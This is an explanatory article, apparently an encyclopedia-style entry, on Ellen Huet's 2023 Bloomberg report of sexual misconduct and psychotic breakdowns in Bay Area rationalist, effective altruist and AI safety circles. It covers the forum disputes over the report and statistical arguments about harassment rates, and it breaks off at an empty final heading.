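# Ellen Huet's 2023 Bloomberg article on abuse and AI fears among the rationalists, and the dispute over it

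## What did the article report, and about whom?

*The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, by the journalist Ellen Huet, ran in Bloomberg Businessweek on 7 March 2023. It covers three overlapping communities in the San Francisco Bay Area (rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers). Women and former members described sexual misconduct, retaliation against those who reported it, and psychotic breakdowns in these communities. Huet argued that fear of an AI catastrophe had helped to excuse and cause this harm. Readers on the communities' own forums disputed the article, and other readers challenged their defences.

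### The communities and the moment

Rationalists try to reason without bias, and many of them worry about AI. Their community grew from the Sequences, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on clear thinking, and from the forum LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It first focused on global poverty and later put large sums into AI safety, research meant to keep advanced AI from causing great harm.

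In the Bay Area these people often shared houses, employers, funders and partners. The rationalist Ozy Brennan interviewed members of several troubled groups around the community for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, including Brennan's own exes and former clients, and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. Two Berkeley organisations were near the centre of the community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, does AI safety research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning. Together they also ran workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, and CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019) included new recruits for MIRI among the benefits it hoped for. Much of the money came from EA. Open Philanthropy, an EA grantmaker, gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2019.

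The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences, and its community health team receives reports of misconduct. Julia Wise of CEA told TIME that she had handled about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to harassment and worse.

Scrutiny of EA was already high when Huet's article came out. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in late 2022, and prosecutors charged him with crimes. According to Carmichael's *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), the collapse intensified existing criticisms of EA. (Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud and money laundering only in November 2023, which prompted McBain's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (2023).) Then, in February 2023, TIME published an article in which seven women connected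 to EA described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault.

Three of the women TIME named, Sonia Joseph, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Rochelle Shen, also spoke to Bloomberg, so the seven women in one article and the eight in the other overlap.

### The argument

Huet wrote that sexual harassment and abuse are "distressingly common" among rationalists, EAs and AI safety researchers, citing interviews with eight women at all levels of the community. All eight described casual misogyny. Five said men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them, and some of the five spoke anonymously because they feared retribution.

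Huet made a claim not only about how often misconduct happens, but also about why people tolerated it. If AI may soon end humanity and a small group may be able to prevent that, a man's behaviour towards women can seem minor compared with his work. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, left a mathematics PhD at Berkeley after he began to take seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years. He told Huet that people will do "all sorts of crazy stuff" once someone convinces them that it helps prevent the end of the world.

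The article also points to many members' belief that rational thought led them to better conclusions than other people's and made the moral codes of "NPCs" obsolete. (NPCs, or non-player characters, are the background figures in video games who have only a few lines.) It also points to the social scene's overlap with the AI industry. Founders, investors and researchers went to the same parties as the young women who hoped to work for them, so a complaint about a man could become a problem at work. The article also covers psychotic breakdowns, chiefly that of Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI.

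Bloomberg ran the article under more than one headline. One was about the consequences of an obsession with AI, and another was about burying bad behaviour. The web address, which survives in the link at the top of the EA Forum thread *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, is about effective altruism's problems going beyond Bankman-Fried. These are different charges, because a fear can harm the people who hold it without hiding anyone's misconduct, and the fault might lie more with the Bay Area rationalist scene than with EA, most of whose members live elsewhere. Readers who saw only the headline or the link could get quite different ideas of what the article alleged and about whom.

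Huet's article states that the allegations do not make AI safety less important. It ends by comparing the AI safety subculture to the paper clip maximizer, an imaginary AI that pursues its single goal of making paper clips so relentlessly that it destroys everything else of value, including people. AI safety researchers use the story to explain how a harmless-sounding goal can become dangerous when nothing else counts. According to Huet, they all know the story, but few seem to notice that their own subculture has the same tunnel vision, with "saving the world" in place of the paper clips and the women as collateral damage. The analogy restates the article's thesis vividly, but the support for that thesis has to come from the testimony.

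### The women who gave their names

The article opens with Sonia Joseph, who was 14 when she first read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction in which Harry is a strict empiricist. She read it four times in her teens and later moved to the Bay Area to work in AI. One rationalist man introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait", "rat" being short for rationalist. She heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and when she asked about them, her peers called these minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

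She alleges sexual misconduct by an AI researcher in the community, whom she had begun to date. She made a report to the San Francisco police, though the report does not establish what happened. She says the allegation split the community and that people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She has since moved to Canada and still works in AI.

Joseph's other account is of a dinner she had at 22 with an older man, whom people had encouraged her to meet for his connections. She says he defended sex between grown men and 12-year-old girls as normal, and even as a noble way to pass knowledge to the young. She says he then followed her home, insisted on staying, and slept on her living-room floor, and that she felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

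TIME had reported the dinner a month earlier and placed it in New York in 2018, while Joseph was still at college. Joseph said she had told her roommate about it, and the roommate confirmed this to TIME. This is better support than most of the accounts have, although the roommate could vouch only for what Joseph said afterwards. The night in the living room appears only in Huet's version. The dinner also took place across the country from the scene Huet's article describes.

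Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, an AI researcher at Google Brain, described pressure more than assault. She says men who already had partners made advances to her at EA meetups and lectured her that monogamy was outdated. She had written about this on the EA Forum in November 2022, warning that a reasonably attractive woman who enters the community gets "a ton of sexual requests to join polycules" (networks of people in overlapping relationships). She wrote that some of the men who asked held influential positions or funded the movement directly. Readers heavily downvoted the post, and she removed it.

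She also told TIME that men had tried to recruit her in this way three times in one year, and that she wrote the post after a particularly troubling incident of sexual harassment, which she declined to describe in public. One commenter called the post bigoted against polyamorous people. Huet wrote that neither polyamory nor a large age gap is harmful in itself, but several of the women said that influential older men used the acceptance of both to get more partners.

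The writer Jacqueline Bryk, whom Huet calls rationalist-adjacent, gave the mildest example. She recalls that a prominent rationalist talked down to her, calling her a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body".

Angela Pang, who was 28, had found the rationalists through posts on the question-and-answer site Quora and was delighted to meet people who thought as she did. She says that someone in the community assaulted her, at first acknowledged having done wrong, and later denied it. A record of the acknowledgement would matter a great deal, but the reader has only Pang's account of it, so the assault remains an allegation. "Everyone believed me, but them believing it wasn't enough," she told Huet. She wanted people to care enough about abuse to do something.

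Rochelle Shen, a startup founder who used to run a group house on the edge of the rationalist scene, describes in the article how a woman in the community who had taken on the job of mediating an allegation of sexual misconduct spoke to her about it. Shen recalls that the mediator repeatedly asked her to consider what might happen to the man, saying, "You don't want to ruin his career," and also told her to think about the consequences for the community. The remark about the man's career could be made in any workplace. The concern for the community is closer to Huet's thesis, though AI did not come up in Shen's account.

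### Anonymous testimony

The account that fits the thesis best comes from a woman who asked Huet not to identify her. She says that a prominent AI researcher sexually abused her. After she confronted him, she says, employers withdrew job offers, conferences cancelled her talks, and organisers took back invitations to AI events. Others in the community told her that allegations of misconduct were harming the advancement of AI safety. One person suggested that the "agentic" option would be to kill herself. (Rationalists call people agentic when they act boldly on their own goals, whatever convention demands.)

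If this is accurate, people openly used the importance of AI safety as a reason for silence, and speaking up severely hurt her career. Readers can't check the account because the article doesn't name her, the researcher, the employers or the conferences. Withdrawn offers and cancelled talks usually leave emails, so someone with access to her correspondence could confirm that part of the story fairly easily. It would be harder to show why the offers were withdrawn.

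Her reason for anonymity is plausible. TIME's sources expressed the same fear, pointing to the small number of people and organisations that control the best jobs in EA. A commenter under *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, who was in touch with some of Huet's sources, wrote that those sources felt safe to talk because they had left these circles and built separate networks. This helps explain why so many of the accounts come from women who have left the community or were on the edge of it to begin with.

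### The case of Brent Dill

Huet relies more on documents in the case of Brent Dill, whom she names. Dill was a rationalist who had done volunteer and paid work for CFAR. In 2018 two people accused him of abuse during their relationships with him. Both were 19 and he was about twice their age. Both said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to press them into extreme BDSM scenarios far beyond what they were comfortable with. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

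Much of the other public information comes from CFAR itself. In a long account from March 2019, CFAR called the allegations credible and said it believed Dill had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. This is an organisation's judgement, not a court's, but CFAR had good reason to prefer a different conclusion.

Dill first commented on LessWrong in 2012 and joined a rationalist group house in Berkeley two years later. He attended two CFAR workshops and helped at three other events as a volunteer or contractor. Some of the staff became his friends. Many found him manipulative at times, and they kept him out of a number of events but had no consistent policy for doing so. He told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", and most of them took this as an unwanted offer of help.

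In 2017, Dill helped at a camp for high-school students, where he invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. A CFAR staff member had asked the camp director for permission on his behalf. Other staff stepped in, but by then the student had already decided not to go. CFAR does not believe that any student was harmed. It stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but let him keep attending other events, a decision it later considered a mistake.

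In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's brought allegations of abuse against him to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel of three unpaid volunteers appointed by CFAR in 2017. One of the three was a CFAR employee. In April the council advised against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders took the advice. They did not know what the former partner had alleged, because the council had left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy. CFAR did not accept this as an excuse, saying its leaders should have noticed that the report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost verbatim and read "like a pro-Brent press release". Dill went to two more CFAR afterparties after the complaint was made.

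In September 2018 three posts on the blogging site Medium made the allegations public. The council responded by emailing a number of people in the community a summary of its earlier investigation. Huet quotes this summary, which described Dill as "aligned with CFAR's goals and strategy", as an ally, and as a man with "a rare kind of agency and a sense of heroic responsibility". The council wrote about how useful he was, although its task was to decide whether he was safe to have around. Joseph and the anonymous woman describe from memory a community that weighed a man's value to the cause against a complaint about him, and the council's email is a written record of this from the time.

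Two days after the email, CFAR apologised, disbanded the council and provisionally banned Dill from its activities and spaces, a precaution it thought right for any allegation of this kind, "proven or not". CFAR found three faults in the email. The council had used the accuser's name, although the accuser had trusted it to be discreet. It had presented a narrow recommendation about access to CFAR's spaces as a verdict on Dill and on everyone who accused him. It had also claimed that the Medium posts contained nothing new, which CFAR said was untrue. According to the later account, however, the January complaint had contained most of the first post, though not the other two.

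Huet's summary conflates these events. She applies CFAR's phrase "terribly inadequate" to the apology, but it comes from the account of March 2019, where it describes how CFAR had responded to the council's report. The substance of her summary still holds, because CFAR's panel had held a complaint since January and CFAR acted only when the accusers went public. CFAR conceded that without the Medium posts, the council's decision might well have made it easier for people to trust him.

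CFAR said it failed partly because it had spent little time vetting volunteers and guests. It had also given the council too few resources and had not made sure that the council studied how to investigate abuse, so the council had no policy on contacting other former partners to look for a pattern. Several staff also felt that Dill had manipulated them. CFAR did not cite fear of AI as a cause, although it added in a note that "larger cultural assumptions" might lie behind its neglect of procedure.

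Brennan later interviewed people from Black Lotus, the Burning Man camp that Dill led. They described sexual boundary violations and coercion into taking drugs. One thought the worst damage came from Dill's teaching that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and took a long time to trust anyone again. Dill had persuaded some members that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once his depression lifted, so almost any sacrifice for him was worthwhile. Some memories were good, and one member who had been stuck for years in a dead-end job discovered at the camp that he could run a team of a dozen people.

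LessWrong also banned Dill, more than a year after the Medium posts. The moderator who announced the ban in *ialdabaoth is banned* (ialdabaoth is Dill's username) gave manipulative argument as the reason and did not rule on the abuse allegations. Several groups had looked into those allegations, and most had decided that he was not welcome. As far as the moderator knew, none of the panels had posted its findings, mainly because of legal liability, and Dill had claimed neither guilt nor innocence.

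## What did critics say it got wrong or left out, and were they right?

### How the two forums received it

The person who linked Huet's article on LessWrong predicted that readers there would respond with "minimization and denial". One reader replied that this was the right response to slander. Others called the article biased and complained that it made no comparison with other groups. Readers voted the post down to a score of about zero, which a commenter on the EA Forum thought completely unwarranted. Another user defended the votes, writing that LessWrong had discussed these cases at length when they first came out and that a hostile journalist should not be able to "make your forum talk for weeks about nothing".

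Some of the LessWrong critics had read only part of the article. The moderator who had banned Dill from the site declined to open the article and judged it from the quoted excerpts. The moderator pointed out that LessWrong had taken Taylor's account of her breakdown seriously and had banned Dill, the only accused man named in those excerpts. That is a fair response about Taylor and Dill, but it doesn't cover the men the article doesn't name.

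Women who work in AI research spoke on both sides. One said she had never experienced anything close to sexual misconduct in the community and thought the article extremely biased. Someone answered that abusers pick their victims and can be charming to everyone else, so her good experience was not evidence against other women's bad ones. A second researcher said she had experienced abuse in these communities. She had been reading LessWrong for research on the inner workings of AI models, but the comments made her want to stop. "This is how women get driven out of AI," she wrote. A third agreed that "it's bad here, as it is everywhere to some degree", but did not intend to leave the field.

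The EA Forum thread had 139 comments and was more divided. Some people thanked the women for speaking and called LessWrong's reaction horrifying, while others went through the article looking for errors and omissions. One reader wrote on LessWrong that they now thought EA groups were probably unsafe to work for because of the defensive comments on the two forums.

### Missing dates

A critic on the EA Forum complained that Huet gave no dates for most of the incidents, although many were years old, and so made them sound ongoing. This is largely right. Huet writes in the present tense that abuse is "distressingly common", but she doesn't date Joseph's allegation against the AI researcher, the assault that Pang describes, the mediation that Shen recalls, or the anonymous woman's lost job offers. She gives Joseph's age at the dinner but not the year, which readers could learn only from TIME.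 She does date the accusations against Dill to 2018, Taylor's stay in hospital to 2017, and the suicides of two people in Taylor's circle to 2018 and 2021.

The same critic also said that, to their knowledge, no MIRI researcher had had a psychotic break in about a decade. That was wrong, because Taylor's had happened less than six years earlier, and Huet gives the year. Another commenter pointed this out and added that in December 2021 Taylor had alleged that at least two former MIRI employees had experienced psychosis in the previous few years.

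Some of the events were recent, too. Gopalakrishnan had published her post about EA meetups only four months before Huet's article. Pang wrote in the EA Forum thread that the man she had reported to CEA was now banned, apparently because other reports about him had come in a few weeks earlier. She did not say when the assault happened, but her case was evidently still active in early 2023.

How much the age of a case matters depends on what the case is meant to prove. One commenter, who had been incensed about Dill in 2018 and had met CFAR's leader to discuss him, asked why, if it was fair to bring Dill up five years later, it would not be fair after eight or ten. A five-year-old case is weak evidence of how men in the community behave now. It is better evidence of how leaders respond to a complaint, if those leaders are still there. Another commenter said that many of the people who had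 shown bad judgement over Dill had kept their positions.

Several people called the whole article old news. They were right about the Dill and Taylor cases, which LessWrong users had argued over for years. But even one of the most dismissive LessWrong commenters singled out Joseph's account of the man who followed her home as new and potentially important, and wanted someone to look into it.

Newcomers had no easy way to find out which incidents were old. One LessWrong commenter was considering writing a full history of the abuse they knew about, so that new people could judge the risk. The commenter thought people had held back from doing this because they feared that hostile articles would quote them out of context.

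### Bans the article did not mention

The EA Forum critic said the article reads as if the accused "didn't face any repercussions and remained esteemed members of the community". This criticism is wrong about Dill, because Huet reports that CFAR banned him after an outcry. It is stronger for the man at the dinner. Several commenters believed they recognised him, and said that CEA had barred him from its events about five years earlier and that he was also unwelcome at some rationalist meetups. If they had the right man, Huet left out something readers would want to know, especially since she also reports women saying they were ostracised "while the men were protected".

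Other commenters replied that his exclusion had been inconsistently enforced. In 2020 he spoke at an unofficial online meetup for readers of a rationalist blog. The blog's author had banned him from meetups and had no part in this one, but the organiser was outside the Bay Area scene and had not heard about the ban. The meetup was announced on LessWrong, and nobody there objected. One commenter compared him to a missing stair, meaning a known danger that insiders avoid without warning newcomers. Another answered that the bans had never been secret. A third had looked for them and found only a post objecting to one ban and a notice that shortened his name.

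A co-founder of CFAR supported his exclusion in 2019 but later apologised publicly and called it unjust. The co-founder admitted that dislike of his criticism of rationalist and EA organisations had played a part, and argued that a community should protect people from manipulative arguments by giving them more information, and should not discourage them from talking to anyone. The apology discussed his style of argument and his yelling, but the passage commenters quoted did not mention sexual misconduct.

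He also appeared in early 2022 on a fund's public list of people who could recommend small grants. When an anonymous commenter mentioned his link to the fund, someone who had worked closely with it replied that the commenter had probably made this up. Another reader found the list in an archive in less than a minute, and the fund's defender apologised. The defender said the man's starting budget had been $200,000, thought this reasonable, and was confident that the man no longer had the role. The defender did not want him in the community but had seen no credible evidence of sexual abuse.

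This assumes the commenters identified the right man. If they did, CEA's ban kept him out of its events but did not stop other people in overlapping circles from giving him an audience or a say over grants. Huet should have mentioned the bans, and the people who cited them as proof that the community had dealt with him should have acknowledged the audience and influence he had elsewhere.

Some critics thought Huet had left the bans out on purpose. No public reply or correction from her or Bloomberg has surfaced, so it is unclear whether she knew about them. If she did, she may have left them out because listing the places that had banned an unnamed man would have helped readers identify him.

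One commenter made a similar objection to Huet's passage on psychosis, which describes rationalists who tried to "jailbreak" their minds, sometimes with psychedelics. The commenter associated this with a breakaway group hostile to the community, and said organisers were hiring extra security to keep its members away. The group might account for some of the episodes, but Taylor had said the two former MIRI employees were not in significant contact with its leader.

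### Which cases readers can check

The longest rebuttal on the EA Forum went through the allegations of assault and misconduct one by one. Its author counted at least two accused men whom the community had banned. In the other cases, the author could not tell what anyone should have done, because Huet does not say who knew about the allegation or whether an EA organisation employed or funded the man. This criticism is good because the article is partly about how a community responded to complaints, and in most cases Huet tells readers very little about who received the complaint and what they did next.

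The count of bans is less persuasive because the cases readers can identify may not be representative. Another commenter argued that women will mostly let a journalist publish identifying details when the community has already turned against the man, while a woman who faced retaliation has more to fear and will withhold them. Suppose a community handles ten cases well and ten badly, and eight women in the first group but only two in the second allow identifying details. Readers can then check ten cases and will find that the community handled eight of them well, although it handled only half of all twenty well.

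Someone replied that there are other reasons for anonymity. A woman may never have told anyone in the community, so nobody had a chance to respond well or badly. She may also have received support and still prefer not to give names. So we can't assume that the hidden cases went badly, but we can't infer from the cases commenters recognised that the hidden ones went well either. By her own account, the anonymous woman's case went very badly.

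Huet's choice of interviewees raises a similar problem. The long rebuttal's author asked how she had found the eight women, whether they all agreed with one another, and whether she would have quoted a woman with a good opinion of the community. Without answers, readers can't tell how representative the eight are. Yudkowsky said from memory that he thought one named source had once made a false allegation about him, and he proposed disregarding her claims unless independent witnesses supported them.

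### EA or the rationalists?

Commenters disagreed about whether the article was more relevant to rationalists or effective altruists (EAs). A LessWrong user suggested that it might be more relevant to the EA Forum, and an EA replied, "please don't try and pin this on us". On the EA Forum, a commenter asked the moderators to pin a notice explaining that the article had more to do with the rationalists.

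The cases mostly support this. Dill and Taylor both belonged to the rationalist scene, and of the women who gave their names, only Gopalakrishnan complained specifically about EA events. Huet usually makes clear which group she is writing about, and one commenter thought she did this better than TIME had. The objection applies more strongly to the article's web address, which mentions only effective altruism, and to the sentence on how common abuse is, which treats rationalists, EAs and AI safety researchers as one subculture.

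TIME described the man at the dinner as connected to EA, while Huet placed him among the rationalists. TIME quoted Joseph as saying that the man had defended "pedophilic relationships between very young women and older men", while Huet's paraphrase gives the girls' age as 12. One commenter, who had been very critical of TIME's article, found Huet's version much more damning because "very young women" had sounded like adults. The accounts don't contradict each other, since TIME's quotation includes the word "pedophilic", but people who read only one could get a different idea of what he had defended and which movement he belonged to.

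Pang's comment is the best evidence for distinguishing between the two communities. She wrote that Julia Wise of CEA had handled her case "extremely respectfully". Wise had wanted to ban the man, while Pang had hoped for more options and felt there was too little structural support to reach a solution she would have been happy with. Her complaint was "much, much more" with rationalist culture, where she thought the lack of moderation emboldened abusers. Huet describes Pang's attraction to EA's ideas but does not say which community let her down, so readers could easily miss this.

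Yet Pang also said she would have reported things far sooner if victims had had more options, or if it had been clear what was EA, what was rationalist and what was only adjacent. The blurring of the two groups made it harder to decide where to take a complaint even before any journalist wrote about it. There were complaints about EA too. Pang had witnessed sexual harassment at least once at an EA conference, where the woman called it out and the man apologised. Another woman, who dealt only with EAs and never with rationalists, wrote that the way of talking about women described in Huet's article felt very familiar.

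### The vote on Gopalakrishnan's post

Huet wrote that readers "strongly downvoted" Gopalakrishnan's post about EA meetups. A commenter called this "misleading at best" but found the article's central point plausible. After the page disappeared, Haupt (2022) asked why on the EA Forum in *What happened to the "Women and Effective Altruism" post?*, and one reader found an archived copy with a net score of +64. Lorenzo Buonanno, a forum moderator, noted that there had been more than 200 votes, and Gopalakrishnan later counted about 75 downvotes.

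These figures are consistent. If each of 200 votes counted for one point, a score of 64 would mean 132 in favour and 68 against. This is approximate, because some users' votes count for more. About a third of the voters disliked the post, which is a lot for a woman's account of unwanted advances, but most approved of it.

Huet's wording was close to Gopalakrishnan's own, in a note on her website that called it "a heavily downvoted post". Haupt objected that nearly everyone would take this to mean the post had a negative score. Another commenter thought the post could at most be called controversial, and that would have been the better word for Huet to use.

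Gopalakrishnan took the post down mainly for reasons other than the votes. She had hoped it would lead to action and decided within a day or two that it would not. The replies felt "mob-like" to her. Some treated her experiences as a normal statistic, some brushed them aside, and some attacked her. She had posted under her own name and felt increasingly unsafe, and her full-time job left her no time to answer.

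Ivy Mazzola, an EA community organiser, replied that many of the comments had been kind, that members of CEA's community health team had publicly offered to talk, and that the post had inspired a project of Mazzola's own. Gopalakrishnan was not persuaded. She said the people who had given her bad experiences had more influence in EA than she did, and she did not expect impartiality where everyone was someone else's friend or lover. She trusted California's police and courts more, because voters there could punish officials for mishandling a case. She added that the women EA had hurt had already left the forum, so its votes would be a poor guide to their opinion.

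## Is misconduct more common in these communities than elsewhere?

### The base-rate objection

Even if every story in Huet's article is true, misconduct may be no more common among rationalists and EAs than in other groups. One LessWrong commenter told readers to "look at the base rates", meaning how often the same thing happens elsewhere. The blogger Scott Alexander had made this argument in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, a 2015 essay on media bias.

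Alexander begins with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who operated on people needlessly for money, harassed colleagues or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. He admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than other professionals. A large enough group will produce plenty of true and shocking stories whatever its rate of misconduct. China has more than a billion people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile writer can cite a million Chinese robbers. Alexander credits the name "Chinese robber fallacy" to Alyssa Vance, who used it to describe attacking one group over a problem that other groups have just as badly. He also asks whether anyone knows if harassment is more or less common in Silicon Valley than in similar industries.

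The argument is weaker for a small group, because a journalist has fewer people to search. But five allegations of assault or misconduct are too few to show a high rate even in a small community. Nathan Young's EA Forum post *EA sexual harassment* (2026) cites a survey in which 35% of American women reported sexual harassment at work at some point in their careers. At that rate, a community with only 1,000 women would include 350 who could report harassment to a journalist. The five allegations can't show that the rate is low either, because Huet was not trying to count cases.

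Her phrase "distressingly common" doesn't strictly mean "more common than elsewhere". A rate can be both distressing and ordinary.

### Under-reporting and women who leave

Another LessWrong commenter called the base-rate argument flawed because victims rarely report sexual assault, women who have been assaulted leave the community, and other women hear the warnings and never join.

Someone replied that victims under-report everywhere, so under-reporting affects the comparison only if it is worse among rationalists. That is right in principle, but it could be worse among them because their jobs and social lives overlap. On the other hand, CEA's community health team asks people to send in even minor complaints, and few social scenes have anything like it. Nobody has measured whether this raises reporting more than the overlap lowers it.

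Departures are a bigger problem for surveys, since a woman who left after an assault will probably not fill in next year's form. The person who replied found this plausible, but suggested that women who think AI safety is important might put up with more before leaving than they would at a games club. A survey would then miss fewer of them, because fewer would have left.

Women who never join a community can't be harassed in it, so their absence can affect the rate only indirectly, by leaving fewer women among the same number of men.

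### What the gender ratio does

A LessWrong commenter gave an example in which 1% of men harass women. A group of 1,000 people that is 10% women has 900 men, so it has 9 harassers for 100 women. An evenly split group of the same size has 5 harassers for 500 women. The first group has nine times as many harassers per woman, although men in both groups are equally likely to harass. In general, the number of harassers per woman is the share of men who harass multiplied by the number of men per woman.

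Each woman's risk is also nine times as high only if a harasser's number of targets doesn't depend on how many women are around. This is plausible for a man who abuses his partners, since he has time for only so many relationships, but less plausible for a man who makes advances at meetups, who may approach more women if more of them come. If each harasser approaches a fixed share of the women present, a woman's risk depends only on how many harassers there are, so it is 1.8 times as high (9 against 5).

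EA's gender ratio is less skewed than the example's, at roughly one woman to two men. One commenter under Young's post put women at 26% of EAs. Another cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which women and non-binary people made up 37% of those working at EA organisations and 29% of the rest.

| Women in a group of 1,000 | Harassers, if 1% of men harass | Risk per woman, if each harasser has a fixed number of targets (even group = 1) | Risk per woman, if each approaches a fixed share of the women (even group = 1) |
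|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 333 | 6.7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |

EA's ratio of men to women could by itself make a woman's risk between a third higher and twice as high as in an evenly mixed group. For her risk to be the same in both, men in EA would have to behave better than men elsewhere. The ratio makes no difference when EA is compared with another field that has two men for every woman.

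### Alexander's reader survey

In 2018 Alexander asked readers of his blog about sexual harassment, and he later posted the results on the EA Forum. Of the women who answered, 99 identified as EAs and 270 did not. Among the EA women, 18% said they had been harassed at work at some time in their lives, compared with 20% of the other women. For harassment outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%.

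These differences are much smaller than their 95% margins of error, which at these sample sizes are about 9 percentage points for harassment at work and about 11 for harassment elsewhere. The true rate at work among EA women could therefore be anywhere from 11 points lower than among the other women to 7 points higher. Seven points higher would be 27% against 20%, which most people would consider a serious difference.

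Alexander also asked men whether they had sexually harassed anyone. At work, 2.1% of 683 EA men said they had, compared with 2.9% of 4,940 other men. Outside work, the figures were 16.2% and 16.5%. These samples are larger, but the differences are still not statistically significant, and the answers depend on men recognising what they did and being willing to admit it.

The survey also asked about harassment over a whole lifetime, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. A woman harassed in a restaurant job at 19 counts as a harassed EA if she joined at 25, and as Alexander pointed out, most EAs have most of their dealings with people outside EA. The comparison group is also odd, because it consists of other readers of the same blog, some of whom may well belong to the rationalist scene Huet described.

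To focus on people more involved in the community, Alexander looked only at Californians, who were more likely to have EA friends and EA jobs. Among them the result reversed, and EA women were more likely than other women to have experienced harassment on many measures. The EA women were also younger and much more often bisexual and polyamorous. Adjusting for sexuality and polyamory did not remove the gap, and he did not adjust for age. Age may not explain the gap, since younger women have had fewer years in which to be harassed, though men may also target them more.

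The Californian result is the most relevant to Huet's article, and it favors her account. But Alexander gave no figures for it, even though a reader asked for them, and he said that all his subgroups were very small. If a fifth of the 99 EA women lived in California, the result would rest on about 20 people. He also split the EAs by type of job and found lower harassment rates in one group and higher rates in another. Anyone who tries several splits will find some differences by chance. He was not sure that the survey supported any conclusion "either way".

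### CEA's cases and the universities

Young's post, dated 21 May 2026, compares complaints to CEA with complaints to universities. The CEA figures come from Wise's *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (2022), which summarises a year of cases, roughly 2021. Wise gave the total as 19, although her list has 20 entries. Many have nothing to do with sex. In one, somebody seemed to be exaggerating their accomplishments, and in another a funder wanted advice about a grant that might damage its reputation.

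Young judged that between 3 and 6 of the cases clearly involved sexual misconduct. Three entries are explicitly sexual: an assault years earlier, unwanted touching in a local group, and a programme participant's discomfort about past romantic or sexual interactions with a staff member. Others, such as a "bad experience during a meeting", are too vague to classify.

Young divided the 3 to 6 cases by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 EAs, which gives a rate of 0.03% to 0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT publish the number of reports to their Title IX offices, which handle complaints under the American law against sex discrimination in education. Those offices receive reports at a rate of about 0.6% to 2% a year and open formal investigations at 0.09% to 0.17%. Young was not convinced that EA is unusually bad and thought a community with these figures was probably better than most.

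Commenters objected that the figures measure different things. One, posting as lilly, compared the chart to a graph of poverty rates in which every country defines poverty differently. Another, Liv Gorton, explained why the errors probably make EA look better than it is. If a student tells a residence adviser that a professor harassed her, the adviser has to report it and the university counts the case, but an EA who tells a colleague about harassment by someone at another organisation doesn't trigger a similar process. Many of the people Young counted as EAs also do little more than read online and donate, while students and staff share a campus, so the average EA has fewer chances to meet a harasser. Wise herself noted that organisers of local groups also handle cases.

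John Salter pointed out that people usually take a complaint about a colleague to their own employer. At first he guessed that this and the shortage of women in EA made Young's figure about 300 times too low. Another commenter replied that there aren't enough EAs for that to be plausible. Salter agreed that his guess was too high, and Young took Salter's revised guess to be a factor of 2 to 20. In the thread under *EA sexual harassment*, Young could "see a case for 5x" but thought the argument would still hold, because the EA figures were 20 to 50 times lower than the universities' figures.

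The gap could be much smaller within Young's own ranges. The top of the EA range is 0.13% and the bottom of the universities' range is 0.6%, which is less than five times as high. If CEA hears about one case in five, the two ranges barely overlap, and if it hears about one in twenty, they mostly overlap. The comparison therefore depends on how many cases CEA never hears about, which nobody knows.

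Young, who attended Durham University, used it as an example of how the number of reported sexual assaults can mislead. Durham made assaults easier to report and then ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults for several years. A low count can mean that few assaults happen or that few people report them.

Lilly's own experience shows how many incidents a count of reports can leave out. She wrote that men had approached her at more than half of the roughly ten EA conferences she had attended. She described flirtatious messages on the conference app, questions such as "what's your type?", and work meetings that turned into one-sided flirting. She could not recall this happening at any of about twenty other professional conferences. She reported none of it because each incident felt minor, reporting seemed like more trouble than it was worth, and she wanted to stay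 on good terms with some of the men. But her main reason was that EA is both a profession and a social scene, so she wasn't sure that the men were breaking any rule, as she would have been at another conference.

Some of this might not count as misconduct in Young's tally, and lilly thinks things have improved. Still, lilly was judging two kinds of conference by the same standard, which isn't possible in Young's comparison. Hers is only one person's impression, though, and other women in the thread had the opposite one. One reported "much, much better experiences" in male-dominated EA spaces than in other male-dominated ones. Another, who works in Washington, said that tipsy older men routinely grope women at work events there. Something similar happened to her once at an EA-linked AI policy event, and the organisers helped her more than she would have expected anywhere else. Wise, who has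 probably heard more complaints than anyone, thought EA was "not that different" from other communities.

None of these figures describes the Bay Area scene in Huet's article. Ian Turner suggested in the thread that harassment might be more common in AI circles or around San Francisco than in the rest of EA, and Young agreed that this was worth investigating. A movement-wide average could easily hide such a difference. If a tenth of EAs lived in a scene with five times the misconduct rate found elsewhere, the movement's average would be only 1.4 times the rate elsewhere. Many rationalists would also have no reason to complain to CEA. The first complaint about Dill went to CFAR's panel, so it would not appear in a count like Young's.

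### CEA's unpublished study

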